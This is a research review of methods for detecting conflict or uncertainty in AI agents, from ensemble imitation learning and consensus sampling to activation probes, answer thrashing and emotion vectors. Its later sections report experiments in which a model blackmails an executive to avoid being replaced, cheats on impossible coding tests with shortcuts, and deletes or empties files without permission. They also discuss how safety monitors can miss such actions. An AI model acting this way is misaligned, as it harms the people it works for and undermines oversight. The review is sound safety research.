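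*CubeDAgger* (2025), for instance, still uses the EnsembleDAgger rule for comparison. The risk estimate does not measure disagreement, and neither it nor the variance would detect two opposed objectives, because the robots in these experiments only have to imitate an expert at one task.

### Asking in proportion to disagreement

A threshold treats a situation just below it as fully safe. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) avoids this by turning disagreement directly into a probability of asking for help. Its agent imitates a demonstrator using a collection of models, each of which gives a probability for every action the demonstrator might take. Each model has a weight that rises when the model predicts the demonstrator's choices well.

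The agent consults only the leading models. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. Suppose three models have weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and α is 0.1. The second model stays because 0.25 exceeds 0.1 × 0.95. The third drops out because 0.05 is less than 0.1 × 1.00. Lowering α to 0.05 or less would keep the third model and make the agent more cautious.

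Each action then gets the lowest probability that any leading model assigns to it, and the agent asks the demonstrator with the probability left over:

P(ask) = 1 − Σₐ minₘ pₘ(a)

Here *a* is an action, *m* is a leading model, and pₘ(a) is the probability that *m* assigns to *a*. Suppose the server agent is learning from a human administrator and has two leading models.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Lowest |
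|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old backups | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Compress them | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Move them to another disk | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent deletes the backups with probability 0.1, compresses them with probability 0.3 and moves them with probability 0.1. In the remaining half of cases it asks the administrator to choose. With two models, the chance of asking is half the sum of the gaps between the probabilities they give each action, here (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5. It is 0 when the models agree and 1 when they have no action in common. If either model gave deletion a probability of 0, the agent would delete the backups only if the administrator chose that option.

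Cohen and colleagues tried the method on an invented travel agency with three clients, who leave if their restaurant recommendations stop matching their tastes. The agent started with about half a million models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. That is 1.5% of all steps, but clients wanted a recommendation in only three of every eight steps, so the agent asked for help with about 4% of recommendations.

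The researchers also proved a guarantee. If a bad event would be very unlikely with the demonstrator always in charge, it stays unlikely when the agent acts, and the agent asks less and less often over time. Earlier proofs about imitation covered only environments that restart after a mistake. This one covers environments that never restart, which suits an agent that could destroy the only copy of something. It has three main conditions:

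- One of the agent's models must match the demonstrator exactly. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic.
- α must be well below the weight that the true model has at the start, so that the true model stays among the leaders. The probability that it always does is at least 1 − α/w, where *w* is that starting weight. With w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001 this is 99%, but engineers don't know *w* and have to estimate it.
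- The environment must react in the same way to an action whether the agent or the demonstrator chose it.

The guarantee is also numerically weak. The proof limits the sum of the cubed asking probabilities to |A|α⁻³(24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of actions. With the values above and three actions, the limit is about 7 × 10¹⁹, so an agent could ask at every step of any realistic run without exceeding it. The limit on bad events also shrinks much more slowly than their probability under the demonstrator. The travel agency example suggests that the method can do far better than the proof guarantees, at least when one of the models is exactly right.

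The method detects missing knowledge about the demonstrator, but it can overlook a conflict of objectives. Suppose the administrator is torn between saving space and keeping data, and deletes backups about half the time. Good models will learn to predict deletion with a probability of 0.5. Since the models agree, the agent never asks, and it imitates the administrator by deleting backups at random about half the time.

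*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a related method for text and images, which combines several generative models and returns an output only if enough of them could plausibly have produced it. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output from it and computes the probability of that output under every model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest of these values divided by the average of all of them, where *s* is the number of models that the user assumes to be safe. After *R* failed attempts, it returns no answer. With three models and *s* = 2, an output with probabilities of 0.30, 0.01 and 0.01 has a 9% chance of acceptance, while one with equal probabilities under all three is always accepted.

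Kalai and colleagues proved that their algorithm's risk of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. However, the algorithm sometimes gives no answer. If *Z* is the overlap between the models, this happens after *R* attempts with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. For R = 10, the probability is 11% when Z is 0.2 and 99% when Z is 0.001, and the researchers warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) makes non-answers less frequent by keeping the rejected outputs. After the last attempt, its algorithm flips a coin to decide whether to return one of the better-scoring rejects. An agent using this method would sometimes act when the models had failed to agree.

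Consensus sampling comes closer than the other methods to detecting a conflict of objectives, since one of the models might disagree because it has a hidden harmful goal. But that conflict would be between separate models, not inside a single agent.

### Repeated runs of a language model

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so one model can act differently when given the same task twice. Researchers can therefore measure disagreement without training a second model. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested agents based on four models on 200 questions that require searching for several facts, for a total of 8,000 runs. Ten runs on one question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions. Accuracy was 82–87% on questions with at most two sequences and 41–65% on those with four or more.

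This signal was only moderately good as an alarm. When a question the agent got wrong was compared with one it got right, the first showed more disagreement 62–78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the agent answered only if three runs agreed, the accuracy of its answers rose to 87–88%, 6–14 percentage points above a single run, but it left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. The server agent would have to compare proposed actions before carrying any of them out, because deleting a folder, unlike searching, can't be harmlessly repeated. This may be practical, because with one of the models, Llama, the runs first diverged at the second step in about half of the tasks.

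*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) concludes that agreement is not a reliable confidence signal for agents. Repeated runs share one set of weights, so they can easily repeat the same mistake. The wording of a prompt can also change a model's answers, so a detector that compares answers to differently worded prompts may pick up reactions to the wording.

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a method intended to distinguish two kinds of doubt. When the agent's stated confidence is low, the method draws three proposals and groups those that mean the same thing. If the proposals differ, it attributes the doubt to missing knowledge, and if they agree but all have low confidence, it treats the task as hard. The paper's term for the first case is "conflictual uncertainty", but the conflict is between answers to one task, not between objectives.

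For coding agents, *Coherence Collapse* (2026) proposes using agreement between parallel runs to confirm that an agent is editing the right part of a program. Its evidence is that successful runs chose the same function 93.7% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show that agreement indicates success, since failed runs might also agree. *CONTRA* (2026) uses differences to decide what to ask the user. It looks for choices that the user's request leaves open, runs code to find which ones would change what the program does, and asks only about those, because the agent doesn't know which option the user wants. With four coding agents, it improved F1, a score that balances precision against recall.

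A simpler approach is to let the agent judge when to ask. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent rates from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open and must ask if the rating reaches a threshold. Two other papers give reasons not to rely on an agent's own judgement, at least without testing it first. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that the point at which models hand a decision to a person varies unpredictably, with a difference of 38 percentage points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, although training and better instructions largely corrected this. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers replaced the task description with a row of x's partway through a task. GPT-5.6-Sol kept acting in 81.3% of its responses in a simulated household and 94.6% in a simulated shop. Comparing runs might not help much here,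 because runs that all follow the same earlier actions could agree on the next one.

Comparing different models can reveal disagreement that repeated runs of one model would miss. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested ten models on when to act and when to ask first, with five trials each. In one storage-cleanup case, 54% of the trials ended in action and 46% in a question, yet six of the ten models made the same decision in all five trials. Over the whole benchmark, the models' agreement on whether to act was 0.685, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a calendar-management case, 94% of the trials ended in action although the majority label was to ask, so even comparing all ten models would have given little warning.

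## Reading conflict from a language model's activations

To compare a language model's evaluations of harm and of progress on a task, researchers first have to build probes that read them, because no part of the model is labelled as either evaluation. Probes work during the model's normal processing, so a detector made of them would not need a second model or repeated runs.

### How a probe stands in for a component

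A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of activations for every token. To train a probe, researchers collect labeled texts, such as descriptions of actions labeled acceptable or unacceptable. They run each text through the model, save the activations (often those at the last token), and train the probe to predict the label from them, leaving the model unchanged.

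Most probes are linear:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If *h* contained only 2 and −1, the weights were 1 and 0.5, and *b* were 0, the weighted sum would be 1.5 and the probability 0.82. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a text's activations lie along it.

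*That's Deprecated!* (2025) explains that a linear classifier does well only if the property is linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can separate the activations with the property from those without it. An accurate probe therefore shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might identify the day a log file was written from the server agent's activations, even if the day has no effect on what the agent deletes.

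Researchers imitate an agent with several value functions by training one probe per value. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) describes doing this for every attention head, a unit within a layer that draws information from other tokens. The method ranks the heads by how accurately their probes predict each value, on the hypothesis that the heads with the most accurate probes contribute most to that value. Accuracy alone can't confirm this hypothesis. Unlike a value function, which helps choose the agent's action, a probe only reads the model's activations and doesn't affect what the model does.

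### A conflict score from two probes

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, built something close to the detector Byrnes had in mind. They trained one probe to read deontological judgments, which depend on rules and duties, and another to read utilitarian judgments, which depend on consequences. The two frameworks give opposite answers to the trolley problem, so a disagreement between them is closer to a conflict between objectives than a disagreement within an ensemble is. However, developers don't usually train a model to pursue deontology and utilitarianism as separate sub-objectives.

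The labels came from ETHICS, a collection of short moral scenarios. The researchers trained probes at every layer of six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and computed the conflict score at 90% of the model's depth, which is layer 29 of 32 in Mistral-7B. They chose that depth because the activations there are highly specialised and close to the output. The score is

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u), with c = 2|p − 0.5|

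where p_d and p_u are the probabilities from the deontology and utilitarian probes, and *c* is a probe's confidence, which is 0 at a probability of 0.5 and 1 at a probability of 0 or 1. Multiplying by the lower confidence keeps the score small whenever either probe is unsure.

| Deontology probe | Utilitarian probe | Gap | Lower confidence | Conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
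| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

In the first row, both probes are confident and opposed, so the score is high. In the second, the utilitarian probe is close to 0.5, so the score is close to zero even though the gap between the probes is still large. The last two rows show a small flaw, since two probes that both have favourable outputs can score higher than two that are mildly opposed. But outputs on the same side of 0.5 never score more than 0.125, so a threshold above that would exclude them.

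Both probes output probabilities, which avoids the problem of units that affects value functions, but only if a probability of 0.9 means the same thing for each probe.

To test the score, Xu and colleagues took prompts that scored in the top and bottom quarters and had the model answer each one ten times at a temperature of 1.2, which makes word choice fairly random. Each answer was A or B, and they measured inconsistency by entropy, which is 0 if all ten answers are the same and 1 if they split evenly. High-conflict prompts produced less consistent answers in all three models they report.

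| Model | Prompts analysed | Correlation with inconsistency | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62 | 0.362 | 13% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 200 | 0.290 | 8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62 | 0.317 | 10% |

The last column is the square of the correlation, so a linear relationship with the score accounts for about 10% of the variation in consistency. The correlations are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.53 for Llama. They may also be higher than they would be in ordinary use, because leaving out the middle half of the prompts tends to inflate a correlation.

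Xu and colleagues started with 200 prompts per model and kept only those with valid choices, which left 62 each for Mistral and Llama. This 69% loss is hard to reconcile with their report that fewer than 5% of answers lacked a clear choice.

Even a strong correlation would have limited value for safety, because the test predicts inconsistent answers rather than harmful ones. If a model chose the harmful option ten times out of ten, its answers would have zero entropy.

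### What else the score could be measuring

After submitting their paper, Xu and colleagues ran further checks and reported the results, which weaken the main finding. They first reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning. The probes' outputs for the original and reworded versions correlated only weakly, so the probes had partly learned the benchmark's wording.

The second check used steering, adding a multiple of a probe's direction to the activations while the model runs. Steering changed whether the model preferred answer A or answer B, but it did not improve ethical accuracy. If the model relied on that direction for its moral judgments, steering should have changed how accurate those judgments were.

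This result makes sense given how the researchers built the data. Every prompt required an answer of A or B. For utilitarianism, each prompt contained two scenarios in random order, and the label recorded whether the more pleasant one came first. For deontology, each prompt contained a scenario and an excuse, and the question was whether the scenario should occur. So one probe learned to identify which of two scenarios is better, and the other learned to identify whether a single scenario is acceptable. When both are applied to the same prompt, at least one is being used on a task it wasn't trained for. Opposite outputs therefore don't necessarily mean that the model is evaluating one action in opposing ways, as internal conflict requires.

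A probe applied outside its training data can still give a confident output. On Llama-3.3-70B, the commonsense probe was right about justice scenarios only 51% of the time, about chance, yet probes' confidence stayed high even in failures like this one. A linear probe measures only how far the activations lie along its direction. Unfamiliar text can lie far along that direction for irrelevant reasons, so the output doesn't show whether an input is unfamiliar.

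The confidence term in the score is supposed to filter out uncertain probes, but it gives no protection here because an unreliable probe can still give a confident output. Suppose the deontology probe correctly gives 0.95 for a familiar scenario, while the utilitarian probe is unreliable on it and gives 0.95 or 0.05 with equal probability. Half of the time the score is 0, and the other half it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even though the model has no conflict. This error is most likely on new kinds of tasks, where an alarm would be most useful.

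The researchers did not control for difficulty either. A hard or ambiguous scenario could make both the probes disagree and the model's answers vary, producing the correlation without any conflict between frameworks. They suggest controlling for simpler signals, such as the gap between the model's scores for its two leading answers. The probes may struggle to improve on that gap. If the model names its choice straight away, its probabilities for A and B largely determine how often ten answers will differ, and obtaining them requires no probe. Xu and colleagues argue that a probe-based score would still be more informative because it identifies which frameworks are in conflict, but this depends on the probes actually detecting the frameworks.

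Retraining also adds some noise. When the researchers retrained the Llama probes five times on resampled data, the scores from different versions correlated at about 0.76, but the set of prompts in the lowest quarter changed a lot. If two versions each placed 100 prompts in that quarter, the reported overlap implies that only about 45 would appear in both. The same test would be needed near the top of the scale, where an alarm threshold would sit.

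### Other probes of moral conflict

Steering has worked better elsewhere for the same two frameworks. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) used probes to find attention heads that carry information about both deontology and utilitarianism. They then looked for layers where the two frameworks share such heads but rely on mostly different units in the next stage of processing, and blocked the path from the shared heads to one framework's units. On 495 everyday dilemmas, Llama-2-7B's utilitarian tendency was 62% before steering, 84% when they suppressed deontology, and 20% when they suppressed utilitarianism. The method was less reliable on Vicuna-7B, where suppressing deontology lowered the utilitarian tendency from 81% to 61% instead of raising it.

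This result shows that intervening inside a model can change which framework it invokes, but it isn't strong evidence that probes detect moral evaluations. Yuan and colleagues chose the units by how closely they aligned with the word for each framework, such as "deontology." They then measured success by the probability that the model would write one word or the other, so the intervention may partly have changed the model's vocabulary. They also report support from human evaluation, but their main measure doesn't record which action the model recommends.

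Researchers can also train a probe on conflict itself. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, used 300 short dilemmas in which two moral concerns conflict. In one, a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain, so care conflicts with authority. Probes for the 15 pairs of concerns were 94.2% accurate on average. Each dilemma probe's direction overlapped with the directions for its two concerns 2.7 times as much as with those for a mismatched pair, but most of the probe's direction was separate from those of its two concerns. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the models represent moral tension itself.

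The comparison texts don't show that the probes detect conflict. Each probe had to distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences, so it could succeed by detecting any moral content. A conflict detector needs to distinguish actions that one concern supports and another opposes from actions that both support. The comparison set would therefore have to include moral texts without a conflict, such as one in which a nurse relieves a patient's pain by following protocol.

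Even a detector that read moral tension perfectly might raise too many alarms. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, divided models' reasoning about moral questions into four steps and identified the leading ethical framework at each step. The leading framework changed between consecutive steps 55–58% of the time, and only 16–18% of answers kept one framework throughout. Changing frameworks is milder than answer thrashing, in which a model swings repeatedly between two answers.

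Switching between frameworks was often useful. In a separate experiment, models that reasoned in set steps were right 60.8% of the time when free to mix frameworks and 53.4% when restricted to one. But answers with the most switching were 1.29 times as susceptible to persuasion. A detector that raised an alarm whenever two frameworks competed would interrupt much ordinary, and even beneficial, deliberation.

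### Conflict between sources of information

The most detailed test of a conflict probe concerns factual contradictions. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that reason at length about text and images. The researchers created contradictions between an image and a description, between an image and common knowledge (for example, a boat sailing across desert sand), and between common knowledge and a misleading prompt. Because these contradictions are between sources of information, they are confusion rather than conflict in Byrnes's terms. Such a probe could miss opposed sub-objectives.

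As the model writes, the probe reads the activations for each token and classifies the token as showing either no conflict or one of the three kinds of contradiction. To label the training data, the researchers had GPT-5 split more than 7,500 responses into about 155,000 small factual claims and classify each one. People checked a tenth of the claims and agreed well with one another about the labels.

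The probe wrongly flagged 11.3% of tokens without conflict and missed 46.6% of tokens with conflict. Only about 4–7% of tokens belonged to a conflicting claim. At 5%, the probe would correctly flag about 27 of every 1,000 tokens and wrongly flag about 107, so roughly four in five flags would be mistakes. That share would probably be higher in ordinary use, because the researchers designed their prompts to provoke contradictions.

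Results were much better for whole claims, scored by the highest probability the probe gave to any token in the claim. The linear probe's AUC was 93.2–98.8%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give 50%. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the probe caught 76.9–97.8% of positive examples, depending on the model and the class. A typical response contains 11 to 19 claims without conflict, so that rate would still mean one or two false alarms per response.

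We should expect less from a live detector for two reasons. GPT-5 marked the boundaries of each claim after the response was complete, whereas a live detector would have to find them as the model writes. The labels also mix conflict with error. GPT-5 marked a claim as "supported" if it was correct, and for two of the three kinds of conflict, the label meant that the claim contradicted the image or accepted a false premise. A model that weighed a misleading prompt and then rejected it would count as having no conflict at that point. The probe may therefore be detecting mistakes caused by conflicting sources, which is useful but different from detecting the conflict itself.

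Tang and colleagues also used the probe to steer what a model writes, making it favour next tokens for which the probe predicted no conflict. This reduced obvious factual errors by about 30%, according to an AI judge. The researchers did not test using the probe to pause the model.

*CRAFT* (2026) uses two probes on medical models that read images and text. One detects whether someone has inserted misleading text, and the other predicts whether the model will follow that text or the image. An alarm needs the first probe, since the second is useful only once a conflict is known to exist.

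### Conflict between instructions

A developer's standing instructions to a model (the system prompt) can contradict a user's request. Companies train models to follow both developers and users, so this case resembles a conflict between sub-objectives more closely than a contradiction between an image and its description does. However, most of the probes predict which instruction the model will follow, not whether a conflict exists.

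Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, built 120,000 prompts with contradictory instructions, such as asking for at least ten sentences and also for fewer than five. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B predicted whether the model would obey the first instruction, the second or neither, with an AUC above 0.89. Steering was less successful. In a small test, steering along the chosen direction made the model follow instructions more closely regardless of who gave them, and random directions sometimes had an effect too.

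Zeng also measured opposition directly, by splitting the model's score for the first token of its answer into a contribution from each instruction. The two contributions had opposite signs in 25.6% of the prompts that set the developer against the user. Since all these prompts contained a contradiction, a detector that looked for opposite signs would have missed about three-quarters of them. A conflict about length may not affect the first token, so measuring later tokens might work better.

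Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, ran a more careful test with 41 pairs of incompatible requirements, such as answering in a structured data format and answering in plain prose. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best probe predicted which requirement the model would follow, with a balanced accuracy of 0.97 (guessing gives 0.5).

A simpler classifier, given only which requirements were in conflict, how the prompt phrased them and which side had which requirement, reached an accuracy of 0.80. The probe beat this baseline by 17 percentage points, compared with 47 over chance. As a second control, shuffling the labels reduced the probe's accuracy to about 0.5, as expected if the original result was not due to overfitting. Probes on two other models beat the simple classifier by 20 and 16 points.

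Llama followed the system prompt in only 13.2% of usable answers on four chosen conflicts. Training a separate probe for each conflict and steering along the average of their directions raised this to 53.0%. Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it to only 15.6%. Accurate probes can point in almost unrelated directions, and the most accurate isn't necessarily the one that affects behaviour. A single failed steering attempt, like the one by Xu and colleagues, may therefore be a sign that the model ignores the information, but it isn't proof.

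Every example in this study's probing data contained a conflict, so an engineer could not use the probe as it stands to decide when to raise an alarm. The requirements concern format, wording and style, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to conflicts that matter for safety.

### What a convincing test would need

For the server agent, engineers would train one probe to detect whether an action advances the task and another to detect whether it causes harm. They should label each training action for both. The set should include actions that advance the task harmlessly, actions that cause harm without advancing the task, and actions on which the two evaluations differ. Otherwise, a high score could simply mean that an action is unusual or morally loaded.

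The probes should be tested on different kinds of situations from those used in training. If they learn from file deletions, the test could use payments or changes to user accounts, along with reworded versions of each case. Randomly splitting one dataset makes the test too easy. In the study by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, for instance, the simple classifier could exploit a requirement's identity only because the same requirements appeared in both training and test data.

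Test prompts also need careful wording, because asking a model to take a side changes the values it expresses. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) scored the written answers of ten models, without reading activations. When the models had to argue for or against a value, their expressed support moved in the requested direction in 93 of 100 model-value combinations. A probe trained on answers like these might detect the assigned role rather than the model's own evaluation.

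The conflict score then has to improve on simple measures of uncertainty, such as the gap between the model's probabilities for acting and not acting, or how often the proposed action changes across repeated runs. Engineers could fit one predictor of harmful actions to these measures alone and a second that also uses the conflict score. If the second predicts no better on new cases, the probes add nothing to the alarm, though they might still help a reviewer understand it.

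A causal intervention would show whether the model uses what the probes read. Engineers could weaken the harm signal just before the agent decides whether to delete the folder with the only copy of the records, and check whether it becomes more willing to delete it. A random change of the same size should have a smaller effect. An alarm could work without passing this test, since a signal can predict an action without causing it. But a signal that doesn't affect the decision may stop predicting it when the situation changes, so engineers would have less reason to trust it on new actions.

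## Signs of conflict in a model's reasoning over time

The two-probe score compares evaluations at a single moment. Another way to look for conflict in one network is to follow it through a task and check whether it keeps switching between incompatible conclusions. Byrnes's sign of conflict, a flipping reward-prediction error, works this way. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the switches appear in the text. If the server agent writes that it should delete a folder, then keep it, then delete it, a simple score could count the reversals. One reversal is ordinary self-correction, but ten suggest an unresolved conflict.

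A record like this can lead people to make three claims that need different evidence:

- The model writes as if it were torn.
- The model's activations represent distress.
- Two processes in the model push it towards different outputs.

Only the claim about two processes describes internal conflict. A model can write as if it were torn because it is voicing a character in a story, and its activations can represent distress because a problem is hard.

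### Answer thrashing

The clearest example comes from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document in which Anthropic, the model's developer, reports its tests of the model. During training, Anthropic saw many cases of answer thrashing, in which the model often used language that reads as distressed.

In the published example, the model has to find the area of a triangle. Its working reaches −S/2 = −12, so the area *S* is 24. The model repeatedly derives 24 but writes 48. It writes "I keep writing 48 by accident," switches to capital letters and attributes the error to a demon. In its final answer, it derives S = 24 and then gives the area as 48.

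The cause was a wrong label in the training data. The label for this problem was 48, and training rewarded the model for matching it. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong labels, and concluded that the model had memorised the rewarded answer while its reasoning led to the correct one.

An attribution graph and an activation oracle both supported this explanation. An attribution graph traces an output back through the features that contributed to it. A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers can link to a concept or an output. The graph for "48" led back to a feature for saying "48" that was active while the model was reading the problem, before it had calculated anything. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in words. The oracle was applied to a token in the problem statement and described a classic geometry problem whose standard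 answer is 48. Such descriptions can include invented details, but this one agrees with the graph.

This is good evidence that something other than the calculation was pushing the model towards 48. The evidence for the opposing process is weaker, because it comes from the model's written working and not a second trace. If writing "48" is the action, the memorised answer supports it and the calculation opposes it, which fits the definition of internal conflict. But the two processes produce different answers to a factual question, rather than serving different sub-objectives such as finishing a task and avoiding harm. This resembles confusion, except that more information wouldn't help, because the model has already worked out the right answer.

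Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model announced that April, also describes thrashing over variable names in code. Wrong labels are therefore not the only cause, and Anthropic now attributes the behaviour more broadly to memorised sequences. The model usually recovered but occasionally gave up and returned something like an empty list. Thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than with Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not see this kind of distress in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and expects it to be rare outside training, so a detector for thrashing may be most useful to developers looking for faulty training problems.

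Models can also waver without any sign of distress. In one test, Anthropic told models to take a harmless action, such as naming a variable "foo", 1% of the time, and gave them a random identifier to base the choice on. The models worked out a suitable rule using the identifier's last two digits, but when the rule required the action, they often hesitated and considered another method. Mythos Preview tended to settle on a method that required no action, and took the action in only 2 of 4,000 trials, against a target of 40. Anthropic doesn't know why. A detector that looked for emotional language or many reversals could easily miss whatever was pushing the model away from the action.

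### Distress as an alarm

Anthropic studied thrashing with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature for panic and anxiety was active in cases of thrashing, but also in many other long chains of reasoning in which the model expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that this feature was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, excluding spurious activations.

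Most alarms would be false if this feature were used to detect thrashing. The Mythos Preview figures imply that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.03% of Opus 4.6's transcripts. If the two rates are comparable, 100,000 episodes would include about 500 with the panic feature active and about 33 with thrashing. Even if the feature caught every case of thrashing, about 14 out of 15 alarms would come from episodes without it. An automatic alarm would probably do worse, because it would also respond to the spurious activations that Anthropic left out.

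Some of the other alarms would occur because a task is difficult. A feature for frustration was active when Opus 4.6 tried to evaluate an integral and its working reduced to I = I. The model was stuck, but nothing in the example suggests that anything was pushing it towards a second answer. Mythos Preview once tried 847 times to get output from a broken command tool, while a signal for desperation gradually rose. An agent in this situation may well need help, but its objectives aren't necessarily in conflict.

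Timing is another problem. Anthropic averaged Mythos Preview's activations over 40 examples of thrashing and found that signals for emotions such as stubbornness and outrage jumped when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing, and fell once the model recovered. Like the late conflict in the simulated letter task, the jump came too late to prevent the first wrong output. The feature for saying "48" was active earlier, but engineers would have had to know in advance which answer to watch for.

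Anthropic has used features like these to review training, where a late signal is still useful. It sampled Mythos Preview's training transcripts and flagged those in which a feature linked to distress, deception or another concern was unusually active. A language model grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which Mythos Preview was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. People then reviewed the most worrying groups. In one episode, Mythos Preview had to delete files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame was active as it considered this plan. The feature helped reviewers find a faulty task, although it did not show that two evaluations were opposed.

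### Scoring transcripts for internal conflict

Anthropic also reports a measure called "internal conflict" in its assessment of whether models might have welfare that matters. It defines this as evidence of "tension between mutually-incompatible beliefs, drives, or values." The definition is broader than what Byrnes meant by internal conflict, because it includes incompatible beliefs, which are confusion.

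Anthropic used a version of Claude Opus 4.5, trained to be helpful without the usual safeguards, to test Opus 4.6 in about 2,400 investigations and score each transcript. On average, Opus 4.6 scored lower for internal conflict than Opus 4.5. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used about 2,300 investigations and two scorers: a version of Opus 4.6 also trained without those safeguards, and Mythos Preview itself. Mythos Preview showed less internal conflict than both Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

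These scores show only that a model writes as if torn. Opus 4.6 scored lower than its predecessor even though it thrashed during training. Both can be true because the investigations differ from the training problems. A falling score could also mean that a model has learned to express less conflict while its internal processes stay the same. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) similarly warns that training a model not to express emotion could teach it to mask its internal states.

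The measure would need further work to serve as a detector, because it compares models by averaging over thousands of transcripts, while a detector has to judge one action at a time. A developer could have a second model score an agent's reasoning before each action, but would first have to test whether high scores predict harmful actions. The second model would also miss any doubts the agent didn't write down.

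### Emotion vectors and dangerous behaviour

Signals inside the model could help detect conflict when its text sounds calm. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion. The researchers averaged the activations over those stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left a direction they call an emotion vector. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. Like a probe's direction, the vector can be used to read or steer activations.

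The researchers tested steering in two situations. In the first, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They measured how often it resorted to blackmail. In the second, the model has to write code that sums a list faster than is realistically possible, but it can cheat with a shortcut that works only for the lists in the test.

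| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

The blackmail rates come from an early, unreleased version of the model, and the released version rarely behaves this way. Cheating on seven impossible coding tasks rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with equally strong steering towards it.

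When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model towards "desperate" on the list task, it cheated without visible emotion. Steering it away from "calm" produced just as much cheating, but with outbursts in capitals. A scorer that read only the text might detect the second case and miss the first. The researchers therefore suggest monitoring the vectors during use and responding to extreme values with extra checks or human review.

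Steering shows that these directions can change behaviour, but a monitor is useful only if their natural activity predicts behaviour, and the evidence for that is thinner. The researchers ran six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each, and the versions that led to more blackmail generally had higher "desperate" activity. Six prompts are too few to estimate how many false alarms a monitor would raise in ordinary use. The directions also respond to other people's emotions. "Desperate" was active while the model read the executive's plea to keep the affair secret, so an agent that answers distressed customers could trigger frequent false alarms.

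A more serious difficulty is that negative emotions sometimes accompany caution. Steering the model away from "nervous" made it blackmail more often and express fewer moral reservations. In the Mythos Preview tests, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which an earlier version had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. It cut each session off just before that action and had the model continue. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect.

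The same pattern appeared without steering. Positive emotion vectors were more active, and negative ones less active, before destructive actions than before harmless deliberation in similar sessions. A monitor that responded only to distress would therefore tend to interrupt the model before harmless deliberation and let destructive actions proceed.

### Emotions or situations

The opposite findings about desperation and calm raise the question of what the vectors measure. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) contrasts two hypotheses. The first is that the model has internal states that work like emotions and drive its behaviour, so monitoring desperation means monitoring a cause of that behaviour. The second is that the model represents features of its situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is monitoring it and whether an action can be undone.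 Because people describe situations in emotional language, emotion vectors would pick up part of this information but miss any part that has no emotional counterpart.

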